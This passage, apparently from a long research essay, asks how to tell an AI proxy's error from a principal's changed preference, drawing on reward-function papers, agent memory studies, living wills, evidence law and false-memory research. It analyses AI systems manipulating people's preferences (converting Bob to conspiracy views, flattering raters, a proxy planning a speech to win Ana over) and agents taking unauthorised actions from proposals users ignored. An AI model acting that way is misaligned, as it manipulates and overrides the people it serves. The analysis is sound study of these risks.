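Sim and colleagues suggest that the agent's reasoning influenced these participants, perhaps by giving them something to reflect on. The participants may also have been polite, or have meant only that the agent's reasons were sensible. Before the next round, two participants who had disagreed with the agent revised the preferences they had given it. They may have learned something about what they wanted, but some participants used the preference settings to steer the agent, so an edit doesn't prove a change of mind. No participant had to live with the results of a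 decision, and the researchers didn't check whether the endorsements lasted.

### Four ways to score a proxy that can change the principal

If a proxy can change the principal, the way we score the proxy may encourage it to do so. Micah Carroll and colleagues model this formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They treat the person's reward function as part of the situation, and each action the AI system takes may change it.

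Let $\theta_t$ be the person's state of mind at step $t$, $a_t$ what the system does, and $R_\theta(a)$ the score that a person in state $\theta$ gives to action $a$. (The full model also includes the person's outward circumstances.) A state of mind includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, so a change in $\theta$ need not be a preference change in the sense used for Ana. Four of the objectives, over $H$ steps, are:

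- Initial reward scores every step by the person's state at the start: $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(a_t)$.
- Real-time reward scores each step by the person's state at that step: $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(a_t)$.
- Final reward scores every step by the person's state at the end: $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(a_t)$.
- Natural-shifts reward scores each step by the states the person might have been in without the system, weighted by their probability: $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \text{no system})\, R_\theta(a_t)$.

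Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step the system can show him some or do nothing. If it shows him some, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it does nothing, he is his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and conspiracy content at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores doing nothing at −100 and conspiracy content at 100. Over three steps, starting with ordinary Bob, the totals are as follows.

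| Objective | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content | Better for the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | 30 | −300 | do nothing |
| Real-time reward | 30 | 100 | convert him |
| Final reward | 30 | 300 | convert him |
| Natural-shifts reward | 30 | −300 | do nothing |

Under real-time reward, the first step subtracts 100 and each later step adds 100, so converting Bob is worthwhile if there are at least three steps. Under final reward, it is worthwhile even with one step, because only Bob's score after the system has converted him counts.

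Initial reward protects ordinary Bob but does badly if he starts out converted. In that case, the system scores 300 for showing him conspiracy content throughout and −300 for leaving him alone. Even if he recovered and wanted the content to stop, the system would still score best by converting him again. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking him again later might not help, because he would ask for more if he were still converted. Natural-shifts reward handles this case better. Without the system, Bob would recover after the first step, so the system scores best by showing him the content once more and then stopping, for a total of 120.

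### What the objectives imply for Ana

Final reward means judging the proxy by what Ana wants when she returns, or at some later time. A proxy trained on this reward would gain as much from changing her mind as from getting the decision right. It could sell whatever she was likely to forget and prepare a speech to win her over when she returned. Carroll and colleagues see a similar problem in the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback. People compare answers after reading them, so a chatbot can win the comparison by flattering them or sounding authoritative.

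Under initial reward, the proxy judges its choices by what Ana wanted when she left. If she was willing to sell then, the proxy has no reason to wait for news that she has reconsidered. It may even have a reason to sell before she can change her mind.

Real-time reward differs from the decision-time standard because it also counts all the later months in which Ana lives with the sale. Suppose keeping the house scores 0 every month. For the first year after the sale, Ana wants the house back and scores each month at −10. She then gets used to her flat and scores each month at 5. The total reaches zero three years after the sale, and from then on real-time reward favors the sale. The decision-time standard still favors keeping the house, because Ana would have said "keep" on the telephone in month eight.

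Adding up scores from different dates can also encourage exaggeration. Ordinary Bob could object more strongly than −100 if he hated the idea enough, but converted Bob could then raise his own score, and the two could keep outbidding each other. Ana could do the same from month to month, so her scores would be hard to trust if she knew how they would be used.

Natural-shifts reward uses the preferences Ana would have developed without the system. Up to month eight, these are her actual preferences, since the proxy had no contact with her and hadn't yet sold anything. After that, they are the preferences she would have if she still had her own house to come home to. If fourteen months of travel have made her long for a settled home, that longing counts, because she would have had it anyway. Her resignation to the flat and her grief for the garden don't count.

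This separates the sale's effects from everything else that happened to Ana, but we can't observe what she would have wanted if her house hadn't been sold. We would have to estimate that from similar people whose proxies kept their houses. We would also have to decide whether "without the system" means no proxy at all or a proxy that only looked after the house. With no proxy, a burst pipe might have ruined the house by month ten, while a proxy that looked after it would have kept it dry.

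### Why all eight objectives have flaws

Optimising natural-shifts reward can also push people into things they will hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. Left alone, he keeps wanting to be a poet but never starts. Both natural-shifts and initial reward favour pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, because they score the result by what Derek would want if he had never tried it.

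The other four objectives have problems of their own:

- Constrained real-time reward allows only behaviour that leaves the person's wishes to develop as they would have anyway. In most of the examples this means doing nothing.
- Myopic reward considers only the current step. It comes closest to the decision-time standard, but it would favour clickbait that people enjoy now and resent later.
- Privileged reward scores everything by one chosen state of mind, such as the person after ideal reflection. Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still push people away from it.
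- ParetoUD allows the system to act only if every state of mind it could produce in the person likes the result at least as well as inaction. Bob would be safe, but Ana's proxy could hardly ever sell a house.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either tends to cause undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use. They argue from small, invented examples with invented scores, which show that each objective can fail but not how often it would.

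The flaws matter most if we use the objectives to train or reward a proxy. Myopic reward is a bad guide to action because it ignores later consequences, but a measure of what Ana wanted in month eight should ignore them. The measure becomes dangerous only if we reward the proxy for accuracy alone, because it then has no incentive to warn her about next year.

Another of the paper's examples has the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but when she is energetic she wants them, even for times when she is tired. Many people who would protect Bob would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana. So we couldn't tell which influence was acceptable even from a complete list of someone's wishes at every date. Such a list would show whether Ana's proxy was accurate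 in month eight, but not whether she should welcome how the sale has changed her.

### Limiting influence instead of forbidding it

*Constructive Alignment*, a direct reply to Carroll and colleagues, objects that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. It treats influence on people's preferences as natural and unavoidable, and argues that the system should improve the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within certain limits.

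One of the limits, reflective endorsement, restricts how dissatisfied the person may be when they look back from their final state of mind. On its own, it has the same weakness as final reward, since converted Bob looks back with pleasure. The paper therefore adds bounded influence, which compares the person's expected preferences under the system with those under some baseline, and caps both the total difference and the change in any one step. A tight enough cap would prevent the system from converting Bob. The system must also keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want, which for Ana would favour a tenant over a buyer.

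This seems more workable than a ban on influence, but it leaves the hardest choices to whoever applies it. The paper doesn't specify how large the caps should be or how to measure a difference in preferences. It also allows different baselines, such as minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. The proxy that sold Ana's house may have changed her a great deal compared with a proxy that did nothing, but hardly at all compared with a typical human proxy, who might also have sold.

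*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) discusses both papers but studies whole populations, so it is less useful for a single returning principal. It notes that personalised assistants usually aim to satisfy the preferences they currently infer, and so fail to account for a user who changes. If Ana's proxy updated its model of her only after she had heard about the sale, it would be learning preferences it had helped create.

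## Records of the principal's wishes made before and during the absence

If Ana wrote down what she wanted before she heard about the sale, neither the sale nor the proxy's explanation of it can have influenced what she wrote. An elicitation record is a dated note, made at the time, of what somebody asked her and what she answered. With such a record, we can compare the proxy's decision with what she said then, not only with her later verdict.

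### Comparing a record with the decision and the verdict

Suppose nobody could reach Ana, but a week before the sale she posted one letter stating a clear wish about the house. Assume for now that the letter is accurate, her answers are consistent and no new facts have come to light. We can compare the letter first with what the proxy did, then with what Ana says now.

| Does the decision match the letter? | Does her present answer match the letter? | Likely explanation |
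|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The proxy was right, Ana hasn't changed, and there is no dispute |
| Yes | No | Preference change |
| No | Yes | Proxy error |
| No | No | Proxy error and preference change |

If Ana wrote "sell" and now says "keep", she has changed. If she wrote "keep" and still says "keep", the proxy made a mistake.

If Ana's written wish matches neither the proxy's decision nor her current view, and the only options were selling and keeping, then she wrote "keep" but now approves of the sale. Anyone relying on her approval alone would miss the proxy's mistake. If there was a third option, such as finding a tenant, she may now prefer that and still object to the sale.

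We can test the proxy by comparing the letter with the proxy's decision, and test whether Ana has changed by comparing the letter with her present answer. One good record can therefore help us answer both questions, which we can't do from her verdict alone.

### Why the date matters

Most records are older than Ana's letter. Usually the only one is an instruction given at departure, so her wishes are known only at the start of the fourteen months and, from her verdict, at the end. If she wanted to sell when she left and wants to keep the house now, she changed her mind at some point, but this evidence alone doesn't show whether she did so before the sale.

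We can make a rough estimate. Let $m$ be the last month in which Ana recorded a wish to sell, and $n$ the first month after the sale in which she recorded a wish to keep the house. If she changed only once, and was equally likely to do so at any time in between, the chance that she had changed before the sale in month eight is

$$\frac{8-m}{n-m}$$

| Last record of "sell" | First record of "keep" | Chance that she changed before the sale |
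|---|---|---|
| Departure | Return | 57% |
| Month three | Return | 45% |
| Month seven | Return | 14% |
| Departure | Month ten | 80% |

If the only record of Ana's wishes dates from her departure, the proxy was more likely than not wrong about month eight, even though it followed her instructions exactly. A letter from month seven makes that error unlikely. These estimates assume she was equally likely to change her mind in any month, which is crude. If her job fell through in month six, she may well have changed her mind then.

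An instruction the principal gave before leaving is much stronger evidence of what she wanted while away when it matches what she says now. If she wanted to keep the house when she left and still wants to, the sale was probably an error, because otherwise she must have changed her mind and then changed it back.

Not everything Ana writes while she is away is useful. If her letter from month six is about the food and the weather, we can't conclude that she still wants to sell. A reply to a question is better evidence. If the proxy somehow gets one message to her in month six, with the buyer's price and deadline in it, her answer concerns a real offer, whereas at departure she could only imagine one. (If the proxy can reach her again in month eight, it should ask her then instead of guessing.)

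A diary entry or an undelivered letter is as good evidence of what Ana wanted as a letter that arrived, although the proxy may not be to blame for missing it.

A record made when Ana returns would also help. Somebody could ask her at the airport what she plans to do with the house and write down her answer before telling her the news.

### What to write down

The record should include the exact question and the options, because wording affects answers. *Enough* (Fagerlin and Schneider, 2004) describes an experiment in which 201 older people considered a medical treatment under different descriptions. 12% chose it when the description was negative, 18% when it used the wording of an existing form, and 30% when it was positive. Over three-quarters changed their answer at least once, though the treatment stayed the same. If Ana's proxy asks "Shall I get rid of the house?" one year and "Would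 you like to keep your home?" the next, her answers may differ even if what she wants hasn't changed.

Ana's reasons help the proxy apply her answer to an offer she didn't foresee. Her confidence matters too, since a different answer later is less surprising if she was barely sure of the first.

She should also list what would reverse her answer, such as her new job falling through. Otherwise, an objection consistent with what she wanted when she left would look like a change of preference.

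The proxy also needs to know how strictly it must follow her answer, and what to do if it suspects that she has changed her mind. *Failure to Engage Hospitalized Elderly Patients and Their Families* (Heyland, Barwich and colleagues, 2013) describes good planning for medical care as including a decision by patients about how much leeway a surrogate will have. In two large studies that Fagerlin and Schneider cite, 71% and 78% of patients preferred to leave the final decision about resuscitation to their family and doctor, even if it went against their own stated preference. If a surrogate for such a patient departs from the written preference, that alone doesn't prove an error.

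Finally, the record needs its writer's name and some sign that the principal confirmed it, because a proxy's summary of a conversation is only the proxy's interpretation until the principal has read it.

### Written instructions and past choices

People may also convey their preferences better by choosing than by describing them. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested this by asking 267 American adults to make decisions about risk. Each participant chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They gave one agent the 13 choices and another the instructions, and had both predict what the participant would choose in 13 new pairs.

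The agent given past choices was right 74% of the time, and the agent given written instructions 71%. That gap is small, but an agent given no information about the participant was right 65% of the time, so all three results fall within nine points. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions, provided they came from harder questions or from questions designed to catch inconsistencies in how people treat risk.

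The weakness seems to lie in how people write. When an AI model wrote the instructions from the same 13 choices, accuracy rose to 73%, and the instructions were more than six times as long. Written instructions still worked better for 28% of participants. Among participants for whom the method made a difference, 56% picked the one that suited them better, which is not clearly better than guessing.

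The whole experiment took participants 27 minutes on average, so lasting changes in preference can hardly explain why about a quarter of the predictions failed. Some participants were probably inconsistent, and some predictions were wrong about what participants preferred.

Ana has probably never sold a house before, so her proxy has few past choices to learn from. It could ask her to make hypothetical ones, such as whether to accept a certain price or rent. These would be weaker evidence than the choices in the experiment, which could affect participants' earnings, but they might reveal a limit she wouldn't think to mention.

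If her choices and instructions conflict, the proxy also needs to know which she wants it to follow. Ellis and Huang gave two AI models both choices and written instructions, and looked at the cases where these pointed to different lotteries. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions in 67% of its cases, and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Two proxies with the same records could therefore disagree about what to do.

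### A good record and a poor one

Here is a record that Ana's proxy might make the day before she leaves.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question and options | "If a buyer offers $380,000 or more while I can't reach you, should I sell, find a tenant or keep the house empty?" |
| Answer | Sell. Her second choice is a tenant. |
| Reasons | She expects to take a job in another city and doesn't want to pay for a new roof on a house she is leaving. |
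| Imaginary choices | $380,000, or a tenant at $1,800 a month: sell. $380,000, or a tenant at $2,800 a month: tenant. |
| Confidence | "Seven out of ten that I'd say the same in a year." |
| What would reverse it | The job falls through, or her sister needs somewhere to live. |
| Later changes of mind | "If I write and tell you not to sell, don't. If you only suspect I've changed my mind, find a tenant." |
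| Suggestions she didn't accept | The proxy suggested selling the furniture as well. Ana didn't answer. |
| Author and confirmation | The proxy wrote this. Ana read it, corrected the price from $360,000, and signed and dated it. |

A poor record of the same conversation might be an undated note: "Talked to Ana about the house. She's OK with selling if it makes sense."

When Ana objects, she and the proxy could both rely on the undated note. She could argue that a sale didn't make sense once her job had fallen through, and the proxy could reply that $400,000 for a house with a bad roof did make sense. We don't know who first suggested selling, whether anybody mentioned a tenant, or whether "OK with" meant that she wanted to sell or only that she wouldn't object.

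The full record makes it easier to distinguish a proxy error from a changed preference. If the job fell through in month six, the sale went against what Ana had asked for, even though her main answer was "sell". If the job is still hers, her sister is comfortably housed, and Ana now says she has learned to value a settled home, her preference has probably changed. We still can't tell from the record whether it had changed by month eight.

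Keeping such detailed records is worthwhile for the few decisions that are expensive or hard to undo, but not for small requests such as asking a neighbour to water the plants. Asking the principal about everything can also backfire. Fagerlin and Schneider describe how reformers replaced vague medical forms with detailed ones that contained more questions than patients could understand.

### The proxy's own prediction

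The proxy should also keep a record. On the day of the offer it might write: "I think there's an 85% chance that Ana would sell at $400,000. Her minimum was $380,000. I've spoken to her sister, who isn't moving. I haven't checked whether the job still exists."

Once Ana has given her verdict, this note helps explain what went wrong. The proxy misjudged her if it predicted "sell" and a lost letter turns up in which she wrote "keep" in month seven. If it predicted "keep" but sold anyway, perhaps because of the roof, it understood her wishes and overrode them. The note also shows that the proxy never asked about the job, which matters for whether it acted reasonably.

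The proxy has to store the prediction before it hears the verdict, preferably somewhere it can't edit, such as in an email to Ana's sister. Otherwise it may later remember being surer than it was. Over many decisions, somebody could also check whether the proxy is right about 85% of the time when it claims to be 85% sure.

A prediction is evidence only of what the proxy believed, and a proxy that expects a dispute may write one to protect itself. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* also notes that the reasoning a language model writes out often doesn't reflect how it reached its decision. The data-sharing system in that paper, ARIEL, links each verdict to the earlier user decisions and the rule behind it, so that the user can check them. An AI proxy's note should similarly include the information the proxy used as well as its stated reasons.

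### Vague living wills and inaccurate charts

Medicine has long used one such record, the living will, in which people state which treatments they would want or refuse if they could no longer decide. Fagerlin and Schneider argue that living wills have failed, and find that each step needed for one to work often fails. A person has to write the will, know what they will want and express it clearly. The document then has to reach whoever is deciding, and that person has to understand and follow it.

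Vagueness is a large part of the problem. When Schneider asked people what was in their living wills, the most common complete answer was "It says I don't want to be a vegetable." That doesn't help a surrogate decide about antibiotics for a patient who can still recognise her children. Conversations with doctors may not make a patient's wishes much clearer. In one study, doctors and patients talked about advance directives for a median of 5.6 minutes, and the doctors asked what patients would want if they became "very, very sick".

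Even a completed document may add little to what a close relative knows. In a randomised trial, surrogates correctly predicted patients' preferences about 70% of the time, whether or not they could consult a living will. But in another study, emergency doctors who had never met the patients predicted their preferences more accurately with a living will than without one. A record may therefore be most useful to a proxy who doesn't know the principal.

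These are arguments against urging everyone to sign a living will. Fagerlin and Schneider could still imagine recommending one to a patient who faces an imminent crisis and has strong, specific preferences. They prefer that most people appoint a surrogate, but it is still difficult for the surrogate to work out what the patient wanted.

A clear document can also go missing. In a study of 182 patients who had completed a living will before going into hospital, only 26% of their charts had accurate information about the will, and 16% contained the form itself.

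Heyland and colleagues measured how well hospital charts matched what patients said. They interviewed 278 patients in 12 Canadian hospitals, mostly very old or seriously ill, about the care they would want if they got worse. Immediately after each interview, a nurse checked the chart for orders about the goals of treatment. Of the 276 patients who stated a preference, 77 had no such order. Among the other 199, the order matched the preference for 30.2%, or about 60 patients. Of those 199, 56 wanted comfort care alone, but only nine had an order for it.

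Changes of mind can't explain much of this, because the interviews took place about three days after admission on average and the nurse checked the chart straight away. More likely, the doctors had never found out what the patients wanted. Only a quarter of the patients said anyone had asked them on admission about earlier discussions or documents. The 30.2% figure makes the charts look somewhat worse than they were, because patients could choose from several levels of care and even a small difference counted as a mismatch.

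The study dates from 2011 and 2012, so the figure may not describe hospitals today, though *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (Sviri, Nagata and colleagues, 2026) still cites it. The paper also cites a study in which more than a third of outpatients with advanced lung, heart or kidney disease changed their preference about resuscitation or ventilation at least once in a year. A preference recorded in a patient's chart may therefore be out of date less than a year later.

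Anyone who trusted those charts and asked the patients again later would conclude that most of them had changed their minds. Smaller error rates can also make people seem to have changed their minds when they haven't. Suppose there are two options, 10% of records are wrong, and 14% of people change their preference, as in the disability scenario of the six-year American survey. If the errors and changes are independent, about 21% of records will disagree with the person's present answer, and about two-fifths of those disagreements will come from errors in the record.

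### Suggestions that an AI agent stores as wishes

An AI agent that keeps its own notes can create a false record of what its user wants. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, the study with the audiobook example, tested how often this happens. The researchers wrote conversation histories spanning several months, in which an assistant proposed a standing arrangement, such as declining all cold sales pitches. The user accepted the proposal in one version and moved on without responding in another.

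Two working personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, kept some of the proposals that users had ignored. They stored 86% to 100% of these kept proposals as confirmed information or as facts about the user, depending on the agent and its language model.

If the proxy recorded a wish the principal never expressed, comparing the record with the decision and the principal's verdict can make a proxy error look like a changed preference. Suppose Ana's proxy once suggested selling the house, she changed the subject, and the proxy noted "Ana wants to sell". The proxy later sells the house, and Ana objects. The decision matches the record and her objection doesn't, so she seems to have changed her mind, although she never wanted to sell. To catch this, somebody has to go back to the original conversation and check whether she agreed.

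Giving an agent more information doesn't necessarily help. Adding the text of the assistant's proposals to one memory system, without noting which ones the user had accepted, raised the share of ignored proposals that the agent carried out from 26% to 53%. Agents with access to the whole conversation also made many mistakes, and in 71% of those cases they had the evidence they needed.

The researchers' remedy is a ledger that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which part of the conversation supports it. The agent must check the ledger and, if necessary, the original conversation before any consequential action. With one memory system, this reduced unauthorised actions from 30% to 9% for a DeepSeek model and from 44% to 8% for a Qwen model.

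The agents still had trouble telling accepted proposals from ignored ones. They were tested on matched pairs of conversations, where the agent should act if the user had accepted the proposal and ask if the user hadn't. With the ledger, the Qwen model got both conversations right in 51% of pairs, and the DeepSeek model in 36%. These were also invented conversations with clear answers. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, users accepted 41% of the assistant's proposals only implicitly. If Ana says "hm, maybe" and goes on packing, a ledger can preserve her words, but somebody still has to decide what she meant.

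### Contradictory histories

Sometimes every entry in the record is accurate, but the principal has contradicted herself. ARIEL's researchers examined 20 of its mistakes and traced five to users whose earlier decisions conflicted with the answer the system was trying to predict. One user had refused to let an assistant share bank details with a business and finance service for making transactions. The system sensibly concluded that the user would also refuse if no purpose was stated, but the user approved.

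Such a case can be mistaken for faulty reasoning. The user may have answered carelessly, or seen a difference between the two requests that the questionnaire didn't capture. A changed preference is unlikely, because each user answered the questionnaire only once.

ARIEL follows the majority when earlier decisions conflict and asks the user when there is a tie. A proxy can't ask a principal who is away, so it needs a rule for ties in advance, such as choosing the option she could most easily reverse.

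A proxy should also keep old entries that conflict with newer ones. Some AI memory systems update or delete an entry when a new one contradicts it. If the system replaces Ana's "sell" from her departure with her "keep" from month five, it has the right instruction for month eight, but nobody can tell afterwards that she changed her mind. Keeping both dated entries would show that she did, and roughly when.

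### How courts treat evidence of past wishes

American evidence law distinguishes between what people say they want now and what they say they wanted earlier. US federal courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(3), printed in H2O's *803(3): State of Mind*, makes an exception for statements of a person's "then-existing state of mind", including motives, intentions and plans. The exception doesn't cover statements of memory or belief offered to prove the fact remembered or believed, unless they concern the person's last will and testament.

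A letter Ana wrote in month seven saying "I want to keep the house" would fit the exception. Her remark to her sister on the day she got home, "I never wanted to sell it", would not fit if she offered it to prove what she had wanted in month eight. She could still testify about month eight herself, and the proxy's lawyer could question her.

The legal text *§ 33.06 Present Mental Condition* explains the exception partly by the fact that people describe their state of mind while they have it, so they don't have to rely on memory. It adds that people are unlikely to misperceive their own thoughts, and that such a statement may be the only evidence available. The experiments on wording suggest that the claim about misperception is a little optimistic, but the point about memory seems right, and errors in recall are a serious problem for Ana's own account.

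It is less clear whether the statement has to be spontaneous. The court in *Kelly v. State* observed that McCormick, a leading treatise on evidence, first describes these statements as spontaneous and probably sincere, but then relies mainly on the fact that they describe the speaker's state of mind at the time. This matters for a planned record like Ana's signed answers, which were not spontaneous but do describe what she wanted that day.

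The Guide to New York Evidence's *State of Mind* traces the exclusion of memories to *Shepard v. United States*, a 1933 Supreme Court case. A dying woman had said her husband had poisoned her, and prosecutors argued that her words showed she wasn't suicidal. Justice Cardozo rejected the argument because jurors would take the words as evidence of what the husband had done. Similarly, Ana's remark about month eight is good evidence that she is upset now, but people could easily take it as proof of what she wanted then.

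Even if a court admits a statement, it may not find it convincing. In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the parents of Nancy Cruzan, who had been in a persistent vegetative state since a car crash, asked to stop her tube feeding. Before the crash she had told a housemate that she wouldn't want to go on living unless she could live at least halfway normally. Missouri's highest court found this remark too unreliable. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a state may require clear and convincing evidence of the patient's wishes. That standard is stricter than the usual civil one, "more likely than not", but less strict than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

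The majority reasoned that a mistaken decision to stop treatment can't be corrected later, unlike a mistaken decision to continue it. Justice Brennan replied in dissent that either mistake is irrevocable for the patient. After the ruling, more friends came forward with memories of what Cruzan had said, and a Missouri judge allowed her parents to stop the feeding.

The majority's argument is about whether to act. It would give Ana's proxy a reason to want strong evidence before selling, because a sale is harder to undo than a delay, but it doesn't justify demanding the same proof when we explain her objection afterwards. If the evidence makes it 70% likely that she changed her mind after the sale, we should say so rather than presume the proxy was wrong until it provides clear and convincing evidence.

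Courts have encouraged people to write their wishes down. Fagerlin and Schneider quote one state supreme court that called a written directive "the most concrete evidence" of a patient's decisions. The court may be right that a document is usually better evidence than a remembered conversation, even if many documents are poor.

In England and Wales, section 4(6) of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires anyone deciding for a person who lacks capacity to consider that person's past and present wishes and feelings, as far as they can reasonably find them out. In particular, they must consider any relevant written statement the person made while they had capacity. They must also consider the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced the person. They then judge what is in the person's best interests, so they can depart from the written statement.

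A valid advance decision to refuse treatment has more force under the same Act, because doctors must follow it if it applies. It doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances have arisen which the person didn't anticipate and which would have affected the decision. It also becomes invalid if the person has since done something clearly inconsistent with it. The Act wouldn't cover Ana, who never lost capacity, but under a similar rule her proxy could no longer rely on her signed instruction to sell the house if she had ordered a new kitchen for it in month five.

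## Why the principal's memory cannot replace a record

Often nobody kept a careful record, and the main evidence of what Ana wanted in month eight is her own memory. "I always wanted to keep that house," she says. If she remembers correctly, the proxy made a mistake. But people who have changed their minds often say the same thing just as sincerely.

### How people work out what they used to want

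In *Relation of Implicit Theories to the Construction of Personal Histories* (1989), the psychologist Michael Ross proposed that people reconstruct their past opinions in two steps. They start from their current opinion, which is easy to notice. Then they ask whether they have any reason to think it used to be different, and adjust. The adjustment depends on what Ross called an implicit theory, a usually unspoken belief about how much such things change. Most people assume their opinions are fairly stable, so they adjust very little.

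Let $x_8$ be how much Ana wanted to keep the house in month eight, $x_{14}$ how much she wants it on return, and $b$ how much she believes she has changed. If she relied on these two steps alone, she would recall $r = x_{14} - b$, and her memory would be wrong by

$$r - x_8 = (x_{14} - x_8) - b$$

This is the actual change minus the change she assumes. The table uses a scale from 0 to 10, where a score above 5 means she would keep the house.

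| Ana's history | Month eight | Return | Change she assumes | What she recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She never changed | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| She changed without noticing | 3 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| She thinks travel transformed her | 7 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

In the first two rows, Ana gives the same account, though the proxy was wrong in the first and right in the second. In the third, the proxy was wrong to sell, but Ana excuses it because she thinks she used to care less about the house. Nobody's recall is quite this mechanical, because real memories contribute too.

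### Opinions recalled after persuasion and after nine years

Goethals and Reckman (1973) tested whether people notice when somebody talks them out of an opinion. *Our Secret Attitude Changes* recounts that they first asked high school students about various social issues, including whether bussing children to different schools would help racial integration. A couple of weeks later, the students discussed bussing in small groups. Each group included someone the researchers had supplied with good arguments for the other side, and many students changed their minds.

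The researchers then asked the students to recall their original answers, and warned that they would check. Students who had not taken part in a discussion recalled their answers fairly well. Those who had changed their minds tended to remember an opinion much closer to their new one. The warning makes it less likely that these students were only trying to look consistent.

The same thing seems to happen when people change gradually. Gregory Markus (1986), in *Stability and Change in Political Attitudes*, used a survey that began in 1965 with 1,669 American high school seniors and their parents. In 1973 and 1982, members of both generations gave their positions on political issues, and in 1982 they also tried to recall what they had said in 1973. On most issues, their recollections were closer to their 1982 views than to their actual 1973 answers. They recalled their overall position between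 liberal and conservative more accurately. Parents reported more stability in their own views than the younger generation did, but their views had not been more stable. Ross's theory would explain that, since people expect older people to have settled opinions.

Some of those 1973 answers may have been casual. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) describe Philip Converse's finding that people's answers to some survey questions varied almost at random over time. Someone who picked an answer without much thought and later recalls a different one may still be right about what they generally believed.

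In Wolfe and Williams's *Poor Metacognitive Awareness of Belief Change* (2018), students read a one-sided argument about whether spanking is an effective form of discipline. Afterwards, their recollections of their initial beliefs tended to lean towards what they now believed. This supports the general effect, though it isn't an exact repeat of the 1973 experiment, which used a discussion instead of a text.

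### False memories of treatment wishes

In *False Memories for End-of-Life Decisions*, Sharman, Garry and colleagues (2008) asked 401 people over 65 to make the kind of choice that medical proxies face: which treatments, such as resuscitation and tube feeding, they would want if they were seriously ill. A year later the participants answered again and tried to recall their first answers. According to the *Los Angeles Times* report *Study questions accuracy of our memory, living wills*, about a third had changed their minds, and most of them didn't think they had.

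Among older adults who had changed a decision, 75% wrongly remembered that their original choice matched their current one. In a second study with younger adults, the figure was 69%. Among the people who would have decided for the older adults, 86% misremembered the original choice in the same way, so a proxy's memory of what Ana said before she left cannot replace a record either.

These figures probably overstate how often people misremember what they really wanted. If a participant carelessly answered "no" the first time and then "yes" the second, the researchers would count both a changed decision and a false memory, even if she had wanted the treatment all along. But she would still misremember what she told the interviewer, and a proxy often knows only her answers.

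Mood may also distort people's memory of their decisions. *Current negative mood encourages changes in end-of-life treatment decisions* (Sharman, 2011) reports a later experiment that put people into a good or bad mood before they made hypothetical treatment decisions. Four weeks later, in the same mood or the opposite one, they made the decisions again and tried to recall their earlier choices. Those in a bad mood at the second session changed more decisions and falsely remembered more of their earlier ones. Ana will probably be upset when she learns that her house is gone, so that is a poor time to ask her what she wanted six months ago.

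People can also misremember the question. A month after reading six medical scenarios, 36 psychology students recalled fewer details correctly than they had at first and supplied more false ones. Some of the false details fitted what they already knew about illness. Ana might similarly remember refusing to sell when she had only refused to sell cheaply.

For the same reason, asking people whether they have changed is a poor way to measure how often people change. *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* surveyed members of two Dutch organisations who held advance directives. Among those who had recently experienced a major life event, between 0.4% and 1.6% said their end-of-life preferences had changed. People who sign such documents probably have firmer views than most, but anyone who had changed without noticing would also have answered "no", so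 these percentages can't be used as the change rate $c$ in the earlier formula.

### How much "I always wanted this" reveals

Suppose 95% of objecting principals whose preferences never changed say they always wanted what they want now, and 75% of those whose preferences did change say the same. The 75% comes from the older adults in the 2008 study, and the 95% is a guess.

In the first group of a hundred principals described earlier, whose proxies are right 90% of the time, 8 objections come from proxy error and 18 from changed preferences. About 7.6 of the 8 principals objecting to a proxy error will say "I always wanted this", but so will 13.5 of the 18 whose preferences changed. Hearing this raises the chance that an objection comes from proxy error only from 31% to 36%. In the group whose proxies are right 80% of the time, that chance rises from 69% to 74%.

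An admission is more informative, because it goes against both Ana's interest in blaming the proxy and people's usual tendency to remember having been consistent. If she says, "I would have sold then, but I feel differently now", the chance that her preference changed rises from 69% to 92% in the first group and from 31% to 69% in the second.

It is uncertain how well these figures apply to the sale of a house, because Ana may remember planning to sell her home better than she would remember ticking a box about tube feeding. If only 30% of people whose preferences changed misremembered their earlier ones, her claim would raise the chance of proxy error in the first group from 31% to about 58%. Her memory would then be useful evidence, but it would not settle the dispute.

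### Asking people to re-rate their earlier state

In some quality-of-life studies, patients rate their health before and after treatment, and at the second session they also rate how healthy they were before treatment. This extra rating, called a then-test, is a new judgement of their earlier health, so they don't have to remember their first rating.

*Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* (McPhail and Haines, 2010) gives an invented example. Six months after prostate surgery, Bill rates his health at 5 out of 10. Looking back, he would give his earlier health a 9, and he thinks he said 6 at the time. His file shows that he said 3. By the ratings he gave at each date, his health has improved by two points, but he feels it has got worse by four.

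Supporters of the then-test think Bill may be using a different standard now. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* points out that people who rate themselves have no external yardstick, only their own standard, which can change. *Increased Effect Sizes in a Mindfulness- and Yoga-Based Intervention* imagines a woman who says, before a course, that she can sometimes notice her emotions without reacting to them. During the course she learns what that involves and realises she was worse at it than she thought. Her later rating of her earlier self would be better informed than her original rating.

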